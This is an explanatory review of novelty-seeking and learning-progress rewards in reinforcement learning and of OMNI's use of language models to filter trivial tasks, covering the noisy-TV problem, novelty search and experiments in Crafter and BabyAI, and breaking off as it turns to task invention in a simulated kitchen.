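# Using language models to judge what is interesting: does it repair degenerate novelty seeking?

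## What goes wrong when a machine seeks novelty for its own sake?

Open-ended learning is an area of machine learning that aims to build systems that keep producing new skills or artifacts indefinitely, with no fixed final goal. In most machine learning, an engineer chooses the task, defines a measure of success and trains the system until it does well enough. An open-ended system has no such stopping point, so it needs a rule for repeatedly choosing what to work on next. The obvious rule is to reward the system for finding new things, but in practice programs rewarded this way tend to get stuck instead of moving on, some on random noise and others on endless slight variations of things they can already do.

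Since 2023, some researchers have used foundation models to try to get novelty-seeking machines unstuck. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad, mostly human-made data and then put to many uses that nobody had in mind during training. Language models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, are foundation models trained on text. People write a great deal about what excites and bores them, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking a language model which tasks people would find interesting. How a language model can help depends on what the older, purely statistical rewards get wrong.

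In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) describe open-ended learning as a cycle with two phases. In the learning phase, the system extracts patterns from its data or skills from its tasks. In the generation phase, it uses what it has learned to produce new data and tasks, which it then learns from. They think researchers understand learning fairly well but generation poorly. A computer can generate unlimited material, but most of it will be gibberish, too hard, or already familiar, so the cycle continues only if something picks out the rest.

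### Intrinsic reward

Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At every step the agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase the total reward over time. Usually the reward comes from outside the agent, such as a game score or one point for reaching the exit of a maze. These extrinsic rewards can be very rare. An agent that wanders through a large maze at random may never reach the exit, so it has nothing to learn from.

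An intrinsic reward is one that the system computes for itself, such as for surprise or learning, and not for an outside goal. Researchers commonly add it to the extrinsic one:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. An open-ended learner may have to do without the extrinsic term altogether. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts current intrinsic rewards by the quantity they measure. Curiosity rewards look at how the agent's predictions fare, entropy rewards at how rarely it has visited a place, and competency rewards at how its choices relate to what happens afterwards.

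Agents can make progress in many games through curiosity alone. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, without extrinsic rewards such as game points. One version still scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suspect this is partly because designers lay out their games so that seeking new sights usually leads to progress.

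### Prediction error and the noisy television

The curiosity reward in those experiments was prediction error, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward in the early 1990s. The agent carries a model that predicts, at each step, what it will observe next. Burda and colleagues write the reward as

reward = −log p( φ(next observation) | current observation, action )

Here p is the probability that the model assigned to what then happened, and φ is a network that condenses the raw image into a shorter list of features. The reward is zero when p is 1 and large when p is very small. If the model produces a single best guess instead of probabilities, the reward is the squared distance between the guess and the outcome.

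An agent is in a corridor where turning left always reveals the same door. The first time, its model predicts the view badly, so the reward is high. With each visit, the prediction error falls towards zero and the reward falls with it, so the agent does better by going somewhere else. In this case, the reward works as its designers intended.

Suppose a television at the end of the corridor shows random static. Even after the model has learned the exact probability of every possible picture, it cannot predict which one comes next. The average reward for watching therefore settles at the entropy of the screen, which is the average surprise that remains when the probabilities are known exactly. For a fair coin, the entropy is one bit per flip, no matter how many times the coin has been flipped. The door no longer gives any reward, so the policy with the highest reward is to stand in front of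 the television, which gives the same average reward forever. This is called the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees stays at a source of random noise because noise never becomes predictable.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic error, which more data would remove, from aleatoric error, which no amount of data would remove. Prediction error combines both, but only the epistemic part helps a learner. Burda and colleagues point out that a novelty seeker can get stuck even when the world isn't truly random, because a model that is too small, a poor learning algorithm or a partly hidden environment also leaves errors that never go away.

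In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried an early repair, which was to have the agent's model predict only changes that the agent could cause or that could affect it. To find these changes, they trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network keeps features that help with this and tends to drop the rest. Leaves blowing in the wind or a television flickering by itself don't help the network infer the action, so they stop producing reward.

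The repair fails when the agent can control the television. If pressing a button changes the channel, the new picture is a consequence of the agent's action but is still impossible to predict. Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem arise in any of their games, so they took the thought experiment "literally" and built it. They used a 3D maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one. The agent never found the reward without curiosity, but with curiosity it typically learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that switched the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently over long enough runs.

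Later measurements also fit the view that the television seriously hinders an agent without stopping it completely. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested an agent that used random network distillation, a method that trains one network to imitate a second, fixed, randomly initialised network and gives reward wherever the imitation is poor. This agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained to reach goals, and its success rate fell by about 11%, against 8% for the other. It still scored better on the usual measure of exploration, covering 91% of all states against 36%, because each flicker of the television counted as a new state. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about newer agents built on language models, also treats this kind of distraction as a known weakness of rewarding surprise.

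### Taking the noise out

If the trouble is that two kinds of error arrive mixed together, one can try to estimate the useless kind and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from a standard decomposition:

expected squared error = noise + bias + variance

An agent's prediction error combines noise, bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the world, bias is the error the model makes even on average over all the data it might have seen, and variance is the error that comes from having seen too little data. Variance is the part worth seeking out, but the agent observes only the total error. The researchers' network therefore predicts both what will come next and how much of the error will be due to chance. The reward is the squared error minus a weighted version of the second prediction. In small grid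 worlds of four and six rooms, this agent and an ordinary prediction-error agent explored about equally well. After the researchers added a television that responded to the agent's actions, only the agent that made both predictions still explored much.

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) uses memory to address the same problem. It rewards the novelty of a surprise rather than its size. A memory network tries to reconstruct each new prediction error, and errors that it reconstructs easily bring little reward. Static produces large errors that the network can pass through, so the reward for watching it soon fades. In the paper's test, the agent carries the television around the maze and can watch it at any moment. Of the curiosity rewards compared, only this one did better than an agent with no curiosity, and only slightly (a task return of 0.9 against 0.85).

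There is a way to avoid estimating noise directly, which is to reward improvement. Learning progress is the recent change in how well the learner does at a task. When the task is prediction, the simplest version is

learning progress = error before a training update − error after it

When the learner practises skills, the measure is usually its success rate. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) gives a form that looks back over a window of time:

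learning progress = | performance now − performance one window ago |

The absolute value bars make a decline count as much as a gain, so the learner also goes back to skills it is losing. Watching static doesn't improve a learner's predictions of it, so pure noise earns zero, as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes for rewards of this family. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider compression progress closely related. It is the number of bits by which a learner shortens its description of its experience when it finds a new regularity.

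The principle is sound, but measuring progress well takes care. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares the rewards in a very simple world, a 30 by 30 grid in which each cell displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in the left half of the grid, while in the right half every pixel is set to black or white at random, with equal probability, on each visit. The agent explores for 35,000 steps while its model learns to predict the patterns. The score is the model's final error on the learnable left half, averaged over five runs (lower is better).

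| What the agent receives reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that answered "half black, half white" for every pixel would score about 7.07, so the prediction-error agent ended up knowing essentially nothing about the half of its world that it could have learned. It had stopped going there within a few thousand steps. One-step learning progress avoided this failure but still did worse than a random walk. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on a single sample, since one comparison before and after an update is a poor measure of how much a model is improving. Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict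 the error on each cell after the update, which gives a steadier estimate of the lowest achievable error. A random walk is a strong competitor in a grid without walls, so the ranking may differ elsewhere, but the result does show that a badly measured curiosity reward can be worse than none.

### Learning progress without a language model

The most thorough test of learning progress against noise comes from Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They took their cue from findings in neuroscience that people keep track of their own learning progress while they explore. Their agent has two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been in the same situation. The reward is the difference:

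reward = error expected of the previous model − error of the current model

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. In front of a television the previous model would have been just as wrong as the current one, and the difference is about zero. In a new room the current model already does better than its predecessor, and the difference is positive.

Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the agent's error with that of one particular old model can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something, although storing and rerunning that model seems simpler than training a second network to predict its errors. Comparing with the expected error instead gives a reward that can't fall below a fixed multiple of the information gained. Under some conditions, this reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. The proofs assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from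 one step to the next. The noise in their experiments often doesn't meet these assumptions, so support for the method depends in good part on the experimental results.

The first test used handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always leads to the same 0, and a picture of a 1 leads to a random digit from 2 to 9. The new reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's noise-subtracting reward took about 400 steps and was higher for the random digits until then. A third method, which rewards an observation for being far from those in memory, gave the random digits a higher reward throughout.

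The next test used three versions of a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In the plain version, the memory-based method was slightly ahead, with 1,276 places visited. The learning-progress agent came first in the other two. It visited 1,434 places when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph, a distraction like the remote control. Averaged over all three versions, it visited 1,348 places, 7.6% more than the runner-up.

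The trade-off is starker in Mountain Car, a control task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Without noise, the learning-progress agent covered 76.5% of the possible states, and four of the six rival methods covered more. When the researchers added a control that froze the car and displayed random numbers, the agent's coverage fell to 67.0%, but this was now the highest of any method. Coverage for the rival based on the 2017 idea of predicting only what the agent can affect fell from 90.9% to 12.8%.

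Results on Atari games support the same conclusion. The learning-progress agent did best in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by less than 5% on the games for which Hou and colleagues give figures, while the method that did best on Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. On Montezuma's Revenge, which rarely awards points, the learning-progress agent was scoring within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least 40 million.

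An agent can learn to turn away from noise using only a record of its own errors, though this seems to make its exploration somewhat weaker where there is no noise. The method doesn't require a language model or any human opinion about whether noise is worth watching.

### Trivial variation

The only criterion in learning progress is that the learner is getting better (or worse) at an activity, and many pointless activities meet it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends its life rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each layout is a trivial variation, meaning a task that is new and learnable but differs from a mastered task only in a detail.

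Suppose an agent is watching a screen that shows the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The best possible guess is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip, even after a thousand flips. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore receives 0.25 per flip for as long as it watches. If the reward is instead for learning progress, meaning the reduction in error over time, the agent receives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 and leaves the screen.

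The other is "collect N wood", with N from 2 to 10, a family of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used as deliberately boring distractions in a simplified 2D version of the game Minecraft. Suppose the agent's success rate at collecting two pieces rises from 10% to 90% with practice. Learning progress over that period is 0.8, and it correctly drops to zero once the success rate levels off. But "collect 3 wood" is a separate task with its own success rate. If that rate starts at 50%, because much of the skill carries over, and climbs to 90%, the agent gains another 0.4 of learning progress. "Collect 4 wood" comes next, and N could keep increasing without limit. Learning progress on each task eventually stops, but there is always another task to provide more, because the formula scores each task separately and ignores how similar the tasks are.

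The coin-flip screen and the wood are both degenerate attractors, activities that keep scoring well on the measure of novelty while the learner learns nothing worthwhile. The learner's own statistics would show a flat error curve for the screen but every curve rising for the wood.

Trivial variation is a trap for learners that generalise imperfectly, as present agents do. An agent that understood what collecting wood involves would succeed at collecting 3 pieces, or 300, on the first attempt, leaving no progress to reward. When Zhang and colleagues let learning progress alone choose the tasks, the agent's practice time shifted to the boring repeats whenever its success rate on them changed. Forgetting may make things worse. A decline also counts as progress, so an agent that gets worse at collecting 3 pieces while it practises collecting 9 has an incentive to return to 3. Even a short list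 of trivial tasks could then keep it busy for a long time.

### Novelty search and the missing walls

Perhaps the fault lies in treating tasks one at a time, and a method that compares each new thing with everything before it would do better. Novelty search makes that comparison. It belongs to evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects some, and copies them with small random changes. Ordinarily the selection favours candidates that come closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, threw out the goal and selected for being different. Their score for a candidate x is the average distance from its behaviour to the behaviours of its k nearest neighbours μ₁ … μₖ:

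ρ(x) = (1/k) × [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ]

The neighbours come from the current population and from a growing archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. A candidate enters the archive if its score passes a threshold, so the same behaviour scores lower the next time it appears.

Lehman and Stanley's main test was a maze with dead ends that lead close to the exit. They defined a simulated robot's behaviour as the spot where it ended up. Selection for closeness to the exit solved the hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the population crowded into the dead ends. Novelty search, which had no information about the exit, solved it in 39 of 40. Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that the search eventually runs out of trivial variations. They give the example of a two-legged robot, which is at first rewarded for falling over in new ways. Once it has used those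 up, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Easy novelties run out only if the supply is limited, and Lehman and Stanley also tested what happens when it isn't. They removed two walls from the hard maze so that robots could leave it and roam an unbounded empty plain. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs. A robot that drives off in a slightly different direction from its predecessors ends where none has ended before, so it scores as well as one that has learned to steer around a corner, and it is much easier to produce. Ordinary goal-directed search solved the same map in only 2 of 100 runs, so this result is no reason to return to it.

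The size of the space does not seem to be the whole explanation. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its position at 200 moments, so each behaviour was a list of 400 numbers and a vast number of pointless detours were possible. Novelty search did about as well as before. They credit this to their networks starting tiny and growing gradually, so that simple, regular behaviours appear before chaotic ones. The search probably struggled on the open plain because even very simple robots could produce endless variety there. Later papers describe the same limits. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, write that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that it can do badly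 when behaviour spaces are vast or include dimensions unrelated to the task.

Novelty search depends heavily on the function dist. If Lehman and Stanley had measured the robots' wheel speeds to the fourth decimal place, every twitch would have counted as novel. They measured final position because they knew that position is what matters in a maze, and they say that the measure has to fit the domain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a related point about rewarding rarity: when there are more possible things than a learner could ever encounter, what counts as rare depends entirely on which things are grouped together. Someone has to decide, for example, whether two table settings count as the same. In novelty search, the researcher makes this decision in advance for each domain, but a learner that is supposed to go on indefinitely will eventually reach domains for which nobody has made it.

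Zhang and colleagues doubt that writing better formulas will work, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Whether or not they are right about formulas in general, the two failures described above are different enough that one repair may not cover both. A learner can find out from its own errors that noise contains nothing to learn, as the experiments of Hou and colleagues show. But a trivial variation does contain something to learn, so the learner's own record counts in favour of it. To reject the variation, the learner needs a way to compare the task with what it can already do, and a view about which differences matter. It would still need protection against noise, since a task that sounds worthwhile may be full of noise or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep learning progress as a guide to what the agent can learn, and add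 a language model's judgment of what is worth learning.

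## How does a language model filter out trivial tasks?

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) is the first full statement of the method. Its basic form starts from a list of tasks that researchers have drawn up in advance, such as "collect wood" or "make a stone pickaxe". The agent tries one task at a time, and OMNI sets how often each one comes up. It is therefore a curriculum, a rule for ordering what a learner practises. Each task has a sampling weight, and its share of the agent's practice is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

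Two things go into the weight. One is learning progress, which comes from the agent's own record of successes and failures. The other comes from a language model prompted to say which tasks people would find novel and worthwhile, given what the agent can already do. Zhang and colleagues call this a model of interestingness. A task needs both to get much practice. (They also ran a test in a simulated kitchen where the language model proposes the tasks, and a successor called OMNI-EPIC has the model write new tasks as computer code.)

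### Measuring what the agent can learn now

The learning-progress half of OMNI predates OMNI itself. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in the video game Minecraft to fetch any of 107 items on command. Many items depend on others, since a player needs certain tools to mine the materials for better tools. An agent that practises items at random therefore spends most of its time on items it cannot get yet.

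Selecting tasks by the change in the agent's success rate avoids a problem with the simpler method of selecting tasks that it completes sometimes but not always. A middling success rate can reflect the environment rather than a lack of skill. Jungle planks exist only in jungles, so if the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, its success rate for jungle planks can never exceed 20%, however skilled it becomes. The simpler method would keep selecting this task after the agent had mastered it, whereas the change in the success rate would be zero once the rate levelled off at 20%.

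Measuring the change is harder than it sounds, because the agent's true success rate is unknown and has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the curriculum compares the average of n attempts now with the average of n attempts some time ago. Kanitscheider and colleagues show that the error in the estimated rate of change is roughly

expected squared error = 2σ² / (n × gap²) + (curvature² × gap²) / 4

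where σ² is the variance of a single attempt, the gap is the time between the two measurements, and the curvature is how sharply the true learning curve bends. If the gap is short, the first term is large and the curriculum mostly measures luck. If the gap is long, the second term is large and it misses what has changed recently. The best gap lies in between, and it depends on the task.

Their solution was to keep two running averages of the success rate for each task. The fast average moves part of the way towards each new measurement, and the slow average follows the fast one in the same manner. Learning progress is the distance between them:

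learning progress = | fast average − slow average |

Suppose the agent's success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 80% and stays there, and each update moves each average a tenth of the way toward its target. After 10 updates, the fast average is 52% and the slow one is 24%, so learning progress is 0.28. After 50 updates, the averages are about 80% and 78%, and learning progress is only 0.02. The agent therefore favors the task while it is getting better at it and stops favoring it afterward.

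OMNI adds a correction before the averaging. Some tasks are so easy that an agent pressing buttons at random will often complete them, and OMNI doesn't count that as skill:

corrected success rate = (success rate − random policy's success rate) / (1 − random policy's success rate)

If random play succeeds 40% of the time and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 50%. An agent that does no better than chance gets zero.

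The next step stretches the scale for low success rates, because going from never to sometimes matters more than polishing a skill that already works. Kanitscheider and colleagues pass both averages through the function

f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), with θ = 0.1

and take the distance between the results. The function leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but it maps a success rate of 10% to 0.5. A rise from 10% to 20% then counts as 0.19 of learning progress, while a rise from 60% to 70% counts as only 0.02, about an eighth as much. A task whose success rate doesn't change still scores zero, whatever the rate is.

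Finally, the curriculum turns these scores into weights. It subtracts the average across tasks, divides by the standard deviation, and puts the result through an S-shaped curve that is steep around the top tenth of tasks and flat beyond it. Most of the practice goes to the few tasks on which the agent is changing fastest, but the flat top prevents one or two of them from getting all of it.

This worked well in Minecraft. Under uniform sampling, the agent learned to obtain only 17 of the 107 items. A bonus for picking up any item on the list raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items that the agent couldn't yet get reliably raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum brought the total to 82. A version that tracked only improvement, not decline, reached 79, but the agent repeatedly forgot skills and had to relearn them. When it got better at finding saplings, for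 example, it spent more time on the surface, lost its underground skills, and didn't return to them until much later. Each of these figures comes from a single run, since a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so the gap between 79 and 82 means little, but the rise from 17 to 82 is much harder to attribute to chance.

This curriculum cannot distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation of an old one. That hardly mattered in Minecraft, because the researchers had listed each item only once.

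### Asking which tasks are boring

OMNI's filter sorts the tasks into an interesting set and a boring set. It first puts the task the agent does best in the interesting set. It then asks the language model which of the other tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that one, and puts those in the boring set. The filter repeats this procedure with whichever unsorted task has the highest success rate, until every task is sorted.

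Suppose an agent succeeds at "collect wood" 90% of the time, at "collect 2 wood" 60% of the time and at "place table" 30% of the time, and has never made a pickaxe. "Collect wood" goes into the interesting set first, and the language model should then label "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and so on as boring. Of the remaining tasks, "place table" has the highest success rate, so it goes in next, and the model filters out "place 2 tables". The model doesn't label "make wood pickaxe" as boring in either round, so the agent will practice it often as soon as it starts to make progress on it.

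"Collect 2 wood" is boring only for an agent that can already collect wood. Learning progress doesn't include this comparison between a new task and the tasks an agent can already do. In OMNI, the language model makes the comparison by reading the two task names, which replaces the distance formula that a researcher has to supply for novelty search.

The language model sorts tasks into interesting and boring based on a prompt. The prompt describes the setting, what the agent already does well, and the tasks to be sorted. It also includes example answers that label numerical repeats and recombinations of known tasks "boring". The language model works only from text and doesn't see the game or watch the agent play.

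The filter then multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001, leaves the interesting ones alone, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose learning progress has given two boring tasks a weight of 0.3 each and one interesting task a weight of 0.1:

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Share without the filter | Weight after the filter | Share with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
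| Boring task A | 0.3 | 42.9% | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Boring task B | 0.3 | 42.9% | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Interesting task | 0.1 | 14.3% | 0.1 | 99.4% |

The interesting task's share of practice rises from about a seventh to nearly all, even though the agent is changing faster on the other two tasks.

Because the filter only multiplies the weights that come from learning progress, it can't make the agent practise a task on which it is making no progress. If the interesting task in the table had a weight of only 0.0001, its share with the filter would be back at 14.3%. The filter also does more harm when the language model labels a valuable task boring than when it labels a trivial task interesting. The trivial task just keeps the weight that learning progress gave it, but the valuable task loses 99.9% of its weight, and the agent may never practise it enough to show that the label was wrong.

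### The tests in Crafter and BabyAI

The main test used Crafter, the simplified Minecraft from which the "collect N wood" tasks come. Zhang and colleagues listed 15 interesting tasks. Six involve collecting something (wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds or water), six involve making a pickaxe or a sword out of wood, stone or iron, and three involve placing a stone, a table or a furnace. They added 90 boring tasks, which were the same activities with a target number, up to ten for collecting and up to five for making or placing. More than 1,000 other tasks were unattainable, meaning the environment never counted an attempt as a success.

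Training followed a "Simon says" format, in which the agent received a task, got one point for completing it, and then received another. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which later rebuilt the experiment, describes a limit of 300 steps per task and 1,500 steps per episode, with a point deducted whenever time runs out. The agent sees the game as a small colour image, together with a code for the current task.

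Zhang and colleagues compared three curricula over 10 runs. A task counts as learned when the agent's success rate on it passes a set threshold.

| Curriculum | Tasks learned, out of 105 attainable | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress alone | 55 | 9 |
| OMNI (learning progress and language model) | 82 | 14 |

Uniform sampling did badly because 91% of the tasks on the list were unattainable and only 15 tasks, or 1.3%, were interesting. Sampling by learning progress avoided the unattainable tasks, but the agent then spread its effort over the numerical repeats and didn't reach the harder skills. With the filter, it learned nearly all of them.

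The agent learned more of the repeats under OMNI than under learning progress alone, even though OMNI's curriculum had cut their weight to a thousandth. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the totals leaves about 68 repeats learned under OMNI and about 46 under learning progress alone. Presumably the harder skills carried over, so an agent that could reliably find and mine iron could also do it five times. This is some evidence that the repeats were trivial for this learner, and not just in the opinion of the people who wrote the list.

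The second test used BabyAI, a grid world of rooms and coloured objects in which the agent follows instructions in simple English. The agent learned 1 task under uniform sampling, 4 under learning progress alone and 8 under OMNI. These numbers are much smaller than in the first test, but the three methods rank in the same order.

### How much judgment did the tests require?

These results show that removing trivial variations improves a curriculum. They are weaker evidence that a language model can judge what is interesting, because Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks counted as boring, and most of these were numerical repeats. The test therefore measures how well the model's labels agree with theirs and how much the agent gains from that agreement. The prompt made agreement even easier because its worked examples included repeats labelled as boring.

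A comparison with an oracle has the same limitation. An oracle is a stand-in that always gives the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues built one by writing rules that pick out the boring tasks. An agent trained with the language model did nearly as well as one trained with the oracle, so a better judge would have helped the agent little on this list. But the oracle is right only by definition, because the same people wrote both the list and the rules. If they had thought making five swords was a worthy goal, they would have written the rules to accept it.

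Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3 with sentence embeddings, a simpler technique that represents phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings. A filter built this way can discard tasks that resemble those the agent already does well, without any measure of whether they are worthwhile. The embeddings matched GPT-3 on the numerical repeats. The main result in Crafter could therefore have come from a filter that treats "collect 3 wood" and "collect 4 wood" as nearly the same phrase.

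GPT-3 did outperform the embeddings on compound tasks, which join several tasks into one, such as collecting wood and then placing a table. Similarity is probably a poor guide here because a compound task reads differently from each of its parts. A language model can work out that an agent able to do both parts has little left to learn. This result is better evidence that the model does more than match words.

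Labelling the compound tasks as boring is still open to dispute. For an agent in Crafter, doing one familiar thing after another may well be a waste of time. In other fields, much of what people value combines known parts in a new way. A cook who can boil water and chop vegetables, for example, still has something to learn from making soup. The worked examples in the prompt include recombinations labelled as boring, so the language model is not left to decide this question for itself.

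One variant replaced the repeated tasks with synonyms. To a person, "gather wood" and "collect wood" are the same task. But the agent in Crafter started with no knowledge of English, so it had to learn through practice what each new phrase meant. GPT-3 at first misjudged what the agent could do, and it sorted the tasks properly only after Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt.

A more capable model might need less help. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the errors those models made are a poor guide to the errors of later ones. The underlying problem is more lasting, because a judge that has learned from human writing has learned what is trivial for people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object more generally that the next step that would teach a human something would not necessarily teach a machine anything. In the synonym test, people noticed the mismatch and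 corrected it. It would be easier to miss in a system meant to run indefinitely on tasks that nobody has reviewed.

One could check the judge against people by testing whether it selects the tasks they would. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that exploring agents of this kind take their notion of interest from a foundation model without making that comparison. In OMNI's main tests, the human judgments are the labels that a handful of researchers gave to a list of game tasks.

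### A simpler rival

Sullivan and colleagues retested OMNI while building Syllabus, a software library that lets researchers use the same curriculum methods in many different games. To check their code, they repeated the Crafter experiment with their own versions of learning progress and OMNI. The success rates matched the originals throughout training. They had kept the original training code and replaced only the curriculum, so the match confirms that the method works as described in this setting, but not that the result would hold elsewhere.

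They then tried a simpler way of choosing tasks, called sampling for learnability. Its score for a task with success rate p is

learnability = p × (1 − p)

The score is zero for tasks that the agent always or never completes, and it peaks at 0.25 for tasks that it completes half the time. It needs only one success rate per task, not a comparison of earlier and later rates. In Crafter, it performed significantly better than learning progress. Because OMNI had improved learning progress by adding a language model filter, Sullivan and colleagues expected the same filter to improve the new score. They tried it on two versions of the method, and neither benefited.

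This result makes the language model's contribution in Crafter look less general. If the agent needed a sense of what is worthwhile to escape the repeats, the filter should have helped whichever score it was added to. The filter may instead have been partly making up for a weakness of learning progress. Suppose the agent's success rate at "collect 3 wood" slips from 95% to 85% and then recovers. Under learning progress, both changes lead to more practice. But the learnability score is low at both success rates (0.05 and 0.13), so the fluctuation doesn't make the task a priority. Sullivan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they leave the success of the simpler score largely unexplained.

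Their measure may also have favoured the simpler score. They report the average success rate over the whole list, and 90 of the 105 attainable tasks on it are repeats, so the measure does not penalise a method for practising trivial variations. A count of the 15 interesting tasks might have shown some benefit from the filter. But Zhang and colleagues found that the filter also raised the overall total, from 55 to 82, and no such gain appeared here.

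Both sets of experiments also have a limitation: Crafter's list contains only 90 repeats, which an agent can get through. Like Lehman and Stanley's enclosed maze, Crafter limits the supply of easy novelties. The learnability score is no better than learning progress at handling an endless series, because each new variation that the agent completes half the time would score the full 0.25. The experiments therefore can't test a language model's judgment where it ought to be most useful, which is where the supply of trivial tasks never ends.

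The filter also depends on tasks having names. Sullivan and colleagues ran other curricula in three more settings: Procgen (a collection of small arcade-style games), the dungeon game NetHack, and Neural MMO (a simulated world with many players). Each task in these settings was a particular level or map, identified only by the number from which the computer generates it. There was no obvious way to describe such a task to a language model or ask whether it was more interesting than another, so they left OMNI out. Most of the curricula they did run failed to improve on random choice outside the games for which researchers had developed them, and OMNI might have done no better.

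### What about the noisy television?

Learning progress, not OMNI's filter, steers the agent away from tasks it can't learn. In Crafter, the success rate on the unattainable tasks stayed at zero, so the curriculum excluded them without using the language model. This is why learning progress alone raised the total from 4 tasks to 55.

Impossible tasks are much easier to deal with than noise, however. A closer equivalent of the television would be a coin-flip task, in which the agent wins half the time whatever it does. In principle learning progress handles this too, since the true success rate is constant, but the curriculum has to estimate that rate from a few attempts. Sullivan and colleagues evaluated each task on four episodes at a time, which for a coin flip typically gives an estimate that is off by 25 percentage points. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and because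 learning progress counts both rises and falls, the remaining fluctuations never cancel out. The agent would therefore keep practising the coin flip a little forever. The learnability score would do far worse, because a coin flip would permanently get the maximum of 0.25, while jungle planks would get 0.16. This weakness couldn't show up in Crafter, because its impossible tasks have a success rate of exactly zero, which makes their learnability score zero too.

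None of OMNI's experiments included a source of noise. The closest was a version of Crafter in which the agent also had to keep itself alive. This adds some luck to the outcome, but the luck is spread over all the tasks, so the agent can't seek it out as it could a flickering screen.

These tests also avoid the original problem of noise attracting the agent, because OMNI rewards the agent for completing tasks. An agent whose task is to collect wood gets no reward for watching a television. Noise becomes a problem again when an agent chooses its own goals from what it sees, since a screen of static keeps giving it new images to aim for. *GRIMGEP* (2020) studies agents whose goals are images and provides a 3D environment for testing noisy distractors. Its method estimates learning progress for the kinds of goals available and steers the agent towards those where it is improving. Nobody ran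 OMNI in an environment like this, so the argument that it would withstand noise relies on experiments that tested learning progress without a language model.

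## What happens when the model also invents the tasks?

In Crafter, researchers wrote the list of tasks and the language model only sorted it. Any such list eventually runs out, so it can't sustain a learner meant to continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues therefore also let GPT-4 propose tasks in AI2-THOR, a near-photorealistic simulated kitchen where an agent can walk around and pick up, open, switch on or slice objects.

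### Chores in a simulated kitchen

A system that invents a task also needs a way to tell when the agent has completed it. GPT-4 did both jobs. Its prompt listed the objects in the kitchen, the tasks the agent already completed more than 60% of the time, and the tasks the agent had tried but couldn't yet do. GPT-4 then suggested three new tasks that should be learnable and interesting, and translated each into a sequence of conditions that a program could check.

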